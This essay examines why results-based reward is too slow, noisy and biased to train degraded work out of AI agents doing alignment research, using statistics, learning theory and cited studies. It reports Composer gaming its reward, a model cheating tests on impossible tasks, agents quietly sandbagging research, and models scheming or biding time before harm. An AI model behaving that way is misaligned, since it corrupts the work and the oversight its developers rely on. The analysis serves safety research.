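# Why outcome feedback is weak for AI-performed safety research

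## How results are supposed to keep AI research honest

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. AI systems already do part of this research. According to *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an early 2026 news article in Transformer, current models can write the code for an experiment, run it and plot the results if they are given a description and some human supervision. AI companies intend to hand over much more of the research, and will then need a way to tell whether the AI's work is any good.

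One possible way to keep AI research honest is outcome feedback, which rewards or penalises work based on how it turned out, regardless of the method used. If a company keeps training the AIs that do its research on this feedback, poor work should become rare. Whether this would happen in alignment research depends on what the field produces and how soon anyone can tell whether the work succeeded.

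### What alignment research produces

Some AI safety research produces experimental findings. For instance, researchers have shown that a language model trained to write insecure code can start to misbehave in ways unrelated to code. Other researchers devise training methods that make a model less prone to flattery or cheating, or build evaluations, which test how often a model does such things. Researchers also make arguments about how a model that nobody has built yet might go wrong, and what evidence would justify trusting it.

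People judge these products in very different ways. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes "number-go-up" work, which is judged mainly by whether some metric improved, from work that resembles normal science, where experts must also ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. He puts much of alignment research in a third category, conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing because no experiment or proof is available at the time. He thinks humanity has a fairly weak record of settling conceptual questions.

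Even the number-go-up work mostly relies on proxy measures, which stand in for what one cares about. For example, a benchmark score for honesty stands in for honesty in actual use. Somebody eventually has to combine all these results into what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely a new AI system is to be safe.

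### Reward and online training

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train a model using scores. The model attempts a task, and a program, a person or another model gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Over many thousands of rounds, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts resembling the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts resembling the low-scoring ones less likely.

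Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the reward it receives. If a coding model earns full reward whenever the tests pass, training reinforces a trick that merely passes the tests as strongly as a real fix. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning also discourages models from pointing out flaws in their own work, because admitting a flaw lowers their reward.

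This kind of training normally happens before release. Online training continues it during use, on users' real tasks. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trains its model Composer this way, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. The company releases a version, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version, sometimes only five hours after the last. Users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. The reward is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of data, which Cursor has. In side-by-side trials, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

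Composer also learned to game the reward. The company had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such gaming is harder to sustain with real users, because people with a job to finish notice when it isn't getting done. That seems right for coding, but it depends on users being able to tell whether the job has been done.

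The worry about AI-performed research is degraded work, meaning research that is worse than the agent could have produced, in ways a reader would not easily notice. The agent may degrade its work deliberately or out of a habit it picked up by accident in training. For example, an agent with five ideas for making a chatbot less prone to flattery might write up four and withhold the best. Or it might test a new training method only on datasets where the method is likely to look good. Neither write-up need contain anything false. Outcome feedback can discourage such work only if the omission eventually lowers the agent's reward. This could happen if somebody later tries the method on the neglected datasets and the disappointing result is used to calculate that reward.

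### Christiano's low-stakes argument

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) makes a theoretical case for expecting scores to be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that all that matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain.

In such a setting, the argument goes, nobody has to foresee the tricky cases. When the tasks change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as its developers keep scoring what it does and training it on the scores. Since a few bad decisions can't do serious harm, the system does little harm overall while it adapts. The remaining problem is to find a good way to score what the system does.

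Christiano also states the argument mathematically. An AI system makes a sequence of T decisions. Let U<sub>t</sub>(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let y<sub>t</sub> be what the system actually outputs and y\*<sub>t</sub> what an aligned system of similar ability would output. The loss from a single decision is U<sub>t</sub>(y\*<sub>t</sub>) − U<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>). Each actual decision sets the starting point for the next, so these losses add up exactly to the total shortfall against a system that was aligned throughout. A developer who could compute U could therefore reduce the total by training on U directly, one decision at a time.

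How far the average shortfall falls also depends on ρ, the largest shortfall a single decision can cause, and k, the delay, counted in decisions, before the developers can train on a decision's score. The goal is a total shortfall of order ρk√T over T decisions. If T is 10,000 and k is 1, the total is about 100ρ, ignoring constant factors, which is an average of ρ/100 per decision. If k is 100, the total is about 10,000ρ, which is no better than getting every decision as wrong as possible, so the bound guarantees nothing. More decisions would eventually bring the average down, provided the situation stays low-stakes for long enough.

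Christiano himself points out two gaps in the proof. The √T guarantee holds for convex problems, where the training algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor solution, but training neural networks is not a convex problem. He expects something similar to hold anyway, partly because a failure to find good solutions would hold back aligned and unaligned models alike. The second gap, which matters more for research, is that the derivation assumes a perfect score. He concedes that nobody can compute U, since the best decision may depend on hard empirical facts "where we don't get any feedback until years later". He therefore asks only that the system do as well in expectation as an aligned one, given what is known at the time.

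None of this amounts to a claim that research results make a good enough score. Christiano chose the low-stakes case because he wanted to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, and he left that problem open. But the argument does show what a score must be like for retraining to do its work:

- It must arrive soon. The delay k multiplies the whole bound, and everything the system does in the meantime goes uncorrected.
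- It must track real quality. Retraining improves whatever the score measures. Christiano warns that even a low-stakes world can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand", and a score that overlooks each piece will not stop that.
- It must come often enough to train on. The guarantee concerns averages over many decisions, and a noisy score needs more of them.

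Behind all of these stands the low-stakes assumption itself, that no single piece of work can do great harm before a correction arrives.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to an AI research agent. Their imagined agent works in an isolated data centre for, say, 12 hours at a time, does what would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. They think this could count as low-stakes because the agent has few ways to affect the outside world and the data centre is reset after each run. Every answer and action gets a score, and the developers retrain the agent after every k steps.

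In this scheme, however, the score comes from a debate rather than from results. AI systems argue over whether an answer is true or an action sensible, and a simulated human judge decides. This solves the problem of delay, since a debate can start as soon as the work is done, but the score is only as accurate as the judging. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such checks might miss a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading, which is very close to the degraded work described above. They do not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way, though they are hopeful about improving the techniques. A developer who waits for results may get a more accurate score but gives up the speed that Christiano's argument relies on.

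### The test suite and the deception detector

One AI agent might have to make a program pass its test suite, a set of automatic checks on what the program does. Another might have to find out whether a new detector of deception in language models works. Many such detectors are probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is lying.

The programming task fits the conditions well. The checks often run in minutes, and a developer can set thousands of similar tasks. The weak point is that a program can pass its tests and still be bad. Models also cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. But any pass on an impossible task proves cheating, and on ordinary tasks developers can add checks or wait for users to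 complain. A single bad program seldom does much harm before somebody fixes it.

The second agent can also produce a number quickly, perhaps in an afternoon, by running the detector on a set of honest and deceptive statements by language models and counting the correct verdicts. Choosing the statements is harder. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some end. A model that gives wrong answers after a trigger phrase may be acting on a trained reflex. A model prompted to play a liar may be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what a model takes to be true, in which case its false statement is sincere.

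A detector's test results can depend heavily on which examples researchers choose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors on models that a prompt had told to lie, and then on models that the researchers had trained to hide something, such as a habit of making up citations. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Three of the detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 on the prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained models. The fourth, a language model that reads the suspect model's written reasoning, still scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

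An agent that tested its lie detector only on lies a model had been prompted to tell could honestly report a success. If its reward rose with the accuracy it reported, this narrow test would earn it a higher reward than a thorough one.

A published figure can also mislead without bad intent. Cooney and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2025 result in which a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. They could match it only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which set the alarm threshold from individual tokens instead of the average for each response. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. A reward based on the published number would have been given in 2025, before the June 2026 correction.

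Later work has left the question less settled, reporting both failures of earlier probes and stronger new ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) re-examined eight earlier probes with three tests that separated truth from things easily mistaken for it. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction while the wrong answer obeyed it. Every earlier probe failed at least one test, which suggests that many of them had partly learned to detect things like obedience or likely wording. The researchers then built a simple probe that passed all three. *Telling FIBS* (2026), published a month later, reports much stronger probes, the best of which scored 0.98 out of a possible 1 at picking out politically motivated falsehoods in models developed in China. Detectors may well be improving fast, but each advance also changed what counts as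 a fair test, so a score from 2025 would have measured something different from one from late 2026.

The detector task does poorly on Christiano's conditions. Researchers get a benchmark score soon, but they find out much later, if at all, whether the detector catches deception in the more capable models it is meant for. The score is only as good a measure of quality as the examples behind it. There are also far fewer questions of this size than coding tasks, and each needs a different kind of test. The stakes may not be low either, because one wrong verdict could matter a great deal if a company cites the detector as grounds for releasing a model.

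### The claim and its rival

The dispute depends on how typical the detector is of alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues think it is quite typical. They write that research on making AI more capable generally has targets that are easy to measure, so researchers can train a model, test it, adjust and try again. In alignment, the ideal signal would be whether a deployed model takes a harmful action its developers did not intend, but nobody can safely wait for that. The stronger claim to be examined is that results in alignment research mostly come too late, are too noisy and are too hard to verify for outcome feedback to train away degraded work.

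The rival claim is that enough alignment research can be scored quickly, and Carlsmith gives grounds for it. Experiments on AI models run at computer speed, researchers can inspect and alter the models almost at will, and the experiments often need less computing power than capabilities research. He also expects that AI systems doing large amounts of this testable research could improve the methods for judging the rest. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence for the rival claim in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to work on ten known faults in models, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits, and the agents reduced them. The researchers caution that the result may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. On the rival view, this limit may not matter if the measurable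 part of the field is large and useful enough to make the rest tractable.

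## How much a late and noisy result can teach

A company might have two AI agents doing alignment research, one that does its best on every project and one whose work is slightly degraded. Both will fail often because research is hard. Whether the company can ever use their results to tell them apart depends on delay, noise and bias. Delay is the time before a result arrives. Noise is random error, as when a grader passes some bad projects and fails some good ones by chance. Bias is consistent error, as when a grader gets the same kind of work wrong every time. The company can make up for delay and noise with more time and money. But if the grader misses exactly the flaws that separate the two agents, its grades contain no information about which agent is better, however many the company collects.

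### Telling two agents apart

Suppose, for illustration, that the careful agent gets a useful result in 30% of its projects and the degraded agent in 24%. Each project ends in a verdict of pass or fail, and we assume for now that every verdict is correct.

The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide to planning medical trials, list the standard multipliers for these two choices, 0.842 and 1.96. With success rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, a common approximation for the number of projects needed from each agent is:

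n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

The terms in square brackets measure how much results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the gap. Putting in 0.30 and 0.24 gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.0036 ≈ 855

The slightly longer formula in the medical guide gives 859.

If each agent works on 20 three-month projects at a time, finishing 855 takes 43 rounds, or nearly 11 years. Three months is a realistic length for a human project. MATS, a programme that pairs fellows with alignment researchers, ran its summer 2026 projects from June through August and offered some fellows an extension of six months or more.

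The same 855 projects take about 86 hours if five run at a time and each takes 30 minutes. Counting only the time spent training models, that is roughly the pace of the agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the blog version of the agent study described earlier. With all other time included, those agents took up to 48 hours to produce around 150 scored methods, so 855 would take them about 11 days.

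Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the gap in success rates quadruples the number of projects needed to detect it. An agent that succeeded only 15% of the time would be detected after about 118 projects, or 18 months at the slow pace. Detecting one that succeeded 27% of the time would take about 3,550 projects and more than 44 years. Results are therefore reasonably good at exposing very bad work but poor at exposing work that is slightly worse than it should be.

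The figure of 855 measures how faint the difference between the agents is. It doesn't estimate how many projects it would take to train the degradation away, because reinforcement learning, unlike a significance test, doesn't require identifying which agent is which, and it can compare several attempts at the same project, which removes variation in project difficulty. But training on the same verdicts still relies on the same faint difference.

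AI agents, unlike people, can work in parallel by the thousand, which reduces the delay and provides the extra verdicts that noise makes necessary. If the company ran all 855 projects at once for each agent, it would have its answer in three months. But it would need enough computing power for 1,710 projects and enough worthwhile questions of a similar kind. For comparison, the summer 2026 MATS cohort, the program's largest so far, had 120 fellows. Parallel projects also don't shorten the wait between one round of training and the next. Ten rounds that each depend on three-month results take two and a half years, regardless of how many copies are running. And if all the projects rely on the same faulty dataset, they may go wrong together, so 855 verdicts would give much less information than 855 independent ones.

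Learning theory gives some support to the idea that delay makes learning worse without preventing it. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied how far an algorithm falls short of the best fixed choice when its feedback arrives late. In stochastic problems, where each option keeps the same success rate, delay adds a fixed amount to the shortfall. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), that amount depends on how many results are still outstanding and does not grow with the length of the process. In adversarial problems, where success rates can change in any way, delay multiplies the shortfall. Christiano's bound is of this harsher kind, with the delay k multiplying everything else.

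Alignment research probably lies somewhere between the two. A good method may stay good for years, but the models it applies to change every few months, and so does the agent doing the research. Changes to the agent are a problem because, according to the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning for language models is very sensitive to stale data, and even moderately outdated attempts can make training stall or become unstable. If a result takes three months to arrive, the company may have retrained the agent many times since the attempt. Developers can reweight old attempts to correct for this, but the reweighting adds noise, so a long enough delay can also make the feedback noisier.

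### When one verdict in five is wrong

Now suppose the grader reverses its verdict at random in one case out of five. The careful agent passes when it succeeds and the grader is right, or when it fails and the grader is wrong, so its pass rate becomes 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 38%. The same sum for the degraded agent gives 34.4%. The gap has shrunk from 6 points to 3.6, and the number of projects needed from each agent rises to:

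n = 7.85 × (0.2356 + 0.2257) / 0.001296 ≈ 2,790

That is 35 years at the slow pace and about 12 days at the fast one. Also, because more projects fail than succeed, a pass is wrong more often than a fail. Of every 38 passes the careful agent gets, 14 are for projects that actually failed.

An error rate of one in five is plausible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on faulty graders in reinforcement learning, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to maths problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones, even though the problems had known answers.

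The shrinking of the gap follows a simple rule. Let J be 1 minus the share of bad work that the grader passes, minus the share of good work that it fails. Here J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, and 0.6 × 6 points is 3.6 points. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that J also governs learning in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. If p is the share of the model's answers that are bad, p changes at the rate:

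dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the size of the training steps and σ is the spread of the rewards. When J is above zero, bad answers die out, and noise affects only how long this takes. When J is zero, training pushes the model in neither direction, "regardless of the sample size". When J is below zero, training favours the bad answers until they take over. The researchers trained a small language model to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards by varying amounts, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

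Other experiments mostly show that training tolerates random errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a model's score on a maths benchmark rose from about 5% to 72% even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With clean rewards it reached 76%. But a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, and under a fixed training budget random errors can lower the final score as well as slow learning. Alignment research with slow results always has a fixed budget, because nobody can wait 35 years for training to make up for the errors.

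### The information in a verdict

Information theory gives another way to see how little each result contains. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass/fail verdict reaches one bit only when the success rate is 50%. At 30% the result is more predictable, and a correct verdict carries at most:

−0.3 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.3) − 0.7 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.7) ≈ 0.88 bits

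If one verdict in five is wrong, the verdict has 0.96 bits of uncertainty, but 0.72 of those bits come from the grader's random error. The verdict therefore provides about 0.24 bits of information about the true result.

These figures measure how much we learn from a verdict about whether the project succeeded. We learn much less about whether the agent was doing its best. If we start with even odds on which of the two agents did the work, a correct verdict gives us about 0.003 bits of information about which one it was, and a noisy verdict gives about 0.001. Nearly all the information in a verdict is about luck and the difficulty of the project.

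Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applies this kind of counting to AI training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative. A model learning to predict text gets roughly three bits from each token late in training, whereas a model learning from pass/fail results gets at most one bit per attempt. An attempt at a hard reasoning problem ran to more than 10,000 tokens at the time, and Ord guesses about a million for tasks that take a person an hour or two.

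*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, derives a similar limit from the mathematics of the usual training method. Each update multiplies a direction, which depends on what the model did, by a number, which depends on how its reward compared with the average. The reward affects only that number, so an update cannot carry more information about the reward than the number contains. Schulman and colleagues estimate that a training run on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. By comparison, running 20 three-month projects at a time for ten years would produce 800 verdicts and about 700 bits, or fewer than 200 if one verdict in five were wrong.

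A model can learn a lot from a few bits of feedback. The essay on why reinforcement learning works argues that these bits are unusually valuable because they all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. It reports that strong gains can appear after as few as ten training steps. Experiments at Thinking Machines also support this view. Training only about 3 million parameters added to an 8-billion-parameter model worked as well on maths problems as training the whole model, which makes sense if there is little information to store. Ord concedes that the value of a bit depends on what it is about, and that the argument from low bit counts may therefore be weaker than it first appears.

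Models that learn from few examples ease the problems of delay and noise because they learn more from each result. But a training step usually contains many attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from 512 attempts per step, according to Thinking Machines. If each attempt were a research project, ten such steps would require 5,120 projects, which would take 64 years at 20 projects every three months. Better algorithms could reduce this number. Thinking Machines note that the limit of about one bit per attempt may apply only to the current family of methods, and that an algorithm that also learned to predict its observations could learn more from each attempt. An agent trained this way would learn a good deal about how experiments turn out, whatever verdict its project received.

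Learning faster leaves two problems unsolved. First, as Rad and colleagues point out, training on results can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows some of the time, so if an agent never does a piece of work carefully, the algorithm has no careful work to reinforce. Second, the reward may not measure exactly what the developers want. The optimistic essay assumes in a footnote that it does, and summarises the general lesson as "variance can be handled with more compute or data, while bias cannot".

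### One verdict for thousands of decisions

A research project involves choosing a question, picking datasets, writing code, and deciding which runs to trust and what to report. If the project fails, it is impossible to tell from the result alone which of these choices was at fault. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it adds further noise to the feedback.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on how to assign credit for an outcome to individual decisions, reports that an AI agent often takes between 10 and more than 100 turns on a task and produces 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. The simplest training methods give every token in the attempt the same credit or blame. If the agent makes one bad decision at turn three and dozens of good ones afterwards, and the task fails, training discourages all of them equally. Over many attempts, good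 decisions should appear more often in successes and the errors in credit should average out, but the number of attempts needed can grow with the length of the task.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives an upper bound on the noise in the standard estimate of how to change the model. The estimate multiplies the final reward by a sum with one term for each decision, and every decision that had no effect on the outcome still adds a random term to the sum. The bound rises in proportion to the number of decisions, so a task with 1,000 decisions might need batches 100 times as large as a task with 10. The actual increase may be smaller, because the noise can be below the bound and because the useful signal also grew with length in the robot-style control tasks that the paper tested. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes the same accumulation of noise in language models and links it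 to training runs that collapse.

More data may not be enough to assign credit correctly. Zhang proves that a record of an agent's actions and their results can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent runs an extra check in half of its projects, for reasons the log doesn't record, and every project succeeds. The log would be the same whether the check rescued those projects or was a risk that happened to do no damage there. To find out, a developer has to go back to the point before the decision, try the alternative and compare the outcomes. That is easy enough for a coding task in a resettable environment, but for a research project it could mean repeating the three months of work that followed the decision.

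Scores for partial success would help. Ord suggests them as a way to get more than one bit from each attempt, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. If graders marked projects on a scale, and the two agents' average marks differed by a quarter of a standard deviation, about 250 projects from each would be enough to tell the agents apart. That would take a little over three years at the slow pace instead of nearly eleven. Scores given partway through a project would also arrive sooner and narrow down which decisions had mattered.

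Grading intermediate steps requires somebody to know what a good step looks like. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 32 proposed methods to cope with intermediate steps whose correctness was unknown or measured only by a proxy. Models trained on such proxies learn to satisfy them, whether or not the steps are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43% of a model's gain in reward from a grader of reasoning steps disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. In another, a small model rewarded by a step grader fell from 71% to 31% on grade-school maths. Researchers avoided this drop by using the step grader only when every attempt at a problem had failed, which suggests that intermediate scores are safer as a supplement to final results than as a replacement. For research on a new lie detector, "uses a large and varied test set" would be a sensible intermediate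 criterion, but a grader would still have to judge whether the test set varies in the ways that matter.

### When the grader misses the flaw

Suppose that in 100 projects, the careful agent gets 30 useful results. The degraded agent gets 24, plus 6 that look just as good but contain a subtle flaw, such as a missing test that would have changed the conclusion. A grader that recognises every ordinary failure but never notices this flaw judges all of the careful agent's projects correctly and 94% of the degraded agent's. That makes it much more accurate than the noisy grader, which is right 80% of the time. But it passes 30 projects from each agent, so no number of projects is enough to tell the agents apart, whereas 2,790 from each are enough with the noisy grader.

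| Grader | Pass rates of careful and degraded agent | Projects needed from each | 20 at a time, three months each | Five at a time, 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 30% and 24% | 855 | 11 years | 86 hours |
| Wrong at random in one case out of five | 38% and 34.4% | 2,790 | 35 years | 12 days |
| Misses five out of six subtle flaws | 30% and 29% | 32,650 | 408 years | 136 days |
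| Misses every subtle flaw | 30% and 30% | No number is enough | Never | Never |

The third grader shows that bias is a matter of degree. As long as the grader catches some of the flaws, a company with fast experiments can still compensate by running more of them. But if a flaw makes a project look better than honest work would, the gap turns negative. Training then encourages the flaw, and does so more reliably with more data. Section one's lie detector, tested only on the easy lies, would be an example.

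Experiments on language models support the distinction between random and consistent errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with several decimal numbers, where they knew every correct answer, and deliberately introduced grading errors. When the grader made a moderate number of random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good. Consistently rejecting correct answers written in a certain format had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

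Graders that consistently passed wrong answers did lasting damage. In one version, the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, nearly every attempt earned the full reward, and the models' performance plateaued well below what they could have achieved. This is probably the best analogy for degraded research, because once work is good enough to pass, doing it properly earns no extra reward. In another version, the grader passed any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write fake code with made-up output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. The grader's initial error rate did not predict which outcome would occur. One pattern of errors caused a collapse, while another with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

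Consistent errors are not always so harmful. Gupta and Joshi report a study using a real set of programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The errors inflated the model's training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed its accuracy on other tests, and the problem did not grow over 800 steps. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends on whether the model can find the grader's errors and reproduce them. A more capable agent is more likely to find them, so better models may reduce the problem of noise but make bias worse. The evidence comes from a narrow range of cases, however. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, most of the tasks were mathematical, and none trained agents on long tasks with a faulty grader.

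Generating many attempts and keeping one that passes has the same limit, even without training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work on code showing that a test suite's wrong approvals cap the quality this method can reach, however much computing power is used.

A different kind of check does help against bias. In the example above, 6 of the degraded agent's 30 passes contain the flaw. If the company had a thorough examination that always caught it, examining 14 of those passes would give a 96% chance of finding at least one flawed pass, while thousands more of the usual verdicts would find none. Training requires more of these examinations. Gupta and Joshi describe how the researchers in the arithmetic experiments alternated the faulty grader with a perfect one. A perfect verdict every ten steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse took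 one every two steps, and even then the models kept producing the behaviour that fooled the faulty grader.

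## Why the result that matters most cannot be observed

An occasional thorough examination can stop a biased grader from spoiling an agent's training, but only if somebody can carry one out. Alignment research eventually has to establish whether a new, more capable AI system is safe to use. The surest test is to use the system and see what happens, but nobody can run that test safely. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could therefore convince a company that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is sabotaging it.

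In the plan they consider, a company uses many copies of its current AI agent, together with human researchers, to work out how to align the next agent. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next agent is to be free of scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that likelihood is high enough, the company puts the new agent to work, including on assessing its own successor.

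### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The argument begins with a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues take from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. A task is crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

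A model can be trained on a fuzzy task if people judge the results reliably. Nobody can write exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but people recognise buses reliably, so their judgements make good training scores. Their judgements make poor scores on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where they are systematically wrong. People are then the biased grader described in the previous section, and adding reviewers who share the bias doesn't correct it.

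Many research tasks have some parts that are easy to score and others that require judgment. In automated red teaming, an agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving. Its successes can be counted, but it also has to use judgment to choose which behaviours to look for, build a setting, interpret what the model did and decide how to present it. Even coding requires some judgment. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that generated code may run while implementing the wrong algorithm. A score based on whether the code runs would reward that mistake.

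In the early stages of automation, people would still make the most important judgements, such as whether a model has really improved or has only learned to do well on the metric. Later, agents would invent metrics, propose research directions and write the safety assessments themselves, while people would read their reports much as a funding body reads reports from its grantees. As agents take over more of the research, more of their work is therefore of a kind that nobody can grade reliably.

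### Direct tests and safe tests

A company could get the most direct evidence about a model's alignment by giving it real opportunities to do serious harm and watching what it did. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute describes a trade-off between how direct a test is and how safe it is. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but if it fails, the patient may already be dead. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

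Some fields have many options between these extremes. Griffin imagines training an AI to make money by having it trade with a virtual wallet, trade with a real one, or raise the value of a company by any legal means. Each option gives more direct feedback than the one before and carries more risk, but a reckless company could probably try even the riskiest several times. Alignment may have no such intermediate options. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), observe the catastrophe and then correct the model.

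Researchers therefore rely on proxy measures and on experiments with weaker models that they have trained to misbehave. These can produce quick, precise results, but someone still has to judge how well they apply to the system the company wants to release. Suppose a model answers honestly in all of 10,000 test conversations. If those were a random sample of conversations from one kind of use, we could be 95% confident that the model lies in fewer than about 0.03% of such conversations. We would have no such limit for situations in which lying could gain the model a great deal of power, because the sample contained none.

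Capability researchers, who try to make AI more able, can measure something much closer to what they want than safety researchers can. Many of the tasks that developers give their models are also far easier to check than to do. Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly check whether it works. Benchmarks are proxies in capability research too, and a model with excellent scores can disappoint its users. But the users then complain, and the company learns of the problem after losing only some business.

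Capability research also has fuzzy tasks. A research idea is hard to judge by itself, but Griffin points out that a good one should eventually raise benchmark scores. Carlsmith adds that models can flatter their users or game their scores in capability research as they can in alignment, so companies have commercial reasons to solve these problems. He finds this only partly reassuring, because a company can try again if a mistake in capability research wastes a training run, but it may not get another chance after a mistake in a safety assessment.

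The claim that nobody can observe the result is much less true of today's models. Companies release them, find out how they misbehave and fix some of the faults. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways. How much we can learn from this experience about later systems depends partly on how suddenly AI changes, which Griffin counts among the main points of disagreement. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike expects AI to take over alignment research through many small improvements, which would let developers adapt their safeguards as they go. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* (2025) argues that current models are already quite smart and very well aligned, so they can monitor the next generation.

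Small steps help, since a test on one model is better evidence about a slightly more capable model than about a vastly more capable one. But at some point a model becomes able to do serious harm for the first time, and tests on its predecessors cannot show how it will use that ability. The monitoring proposal also assumes that today's models are well aligned, which researchers have mostly judged from the same kinds of proxies.

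### When iteration comes too late

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has generally progressed even though scientists often hold mistaken beliefs, sometimes for decades. Researchers build on an idea, find that its predictions fail, and revise it. This works well in fields like physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields like psychology, where they are harder to test.

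Alignment researchers can correct many errors through iteration. For example, later tests exposed flaws in the earlier lie-detector probes discussed in section one, and researchers built better ones without any disaster. But iteration fails for the final judgement that a system is safe to release, because the test that exposes an error in that judgement could itself be a catastrophe.

Even a series of successful releases would be weak evidence that a company's assessments were good. Suppose a careful method leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster at each release, and a careless method leaves a 5% chance. The chance of ten releases without a disaster is 99% (0.999<sup>10</sup>) with the careful method and 60% (0.95<sup>10</sup>) with the careless one. Ten good outcomes are therefore only 1.65 times as likely with the careful method as with the careless one. A release would also count as a success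 while the model was waiting for a better opportunity to do harm.

### The errors that reviewers miss

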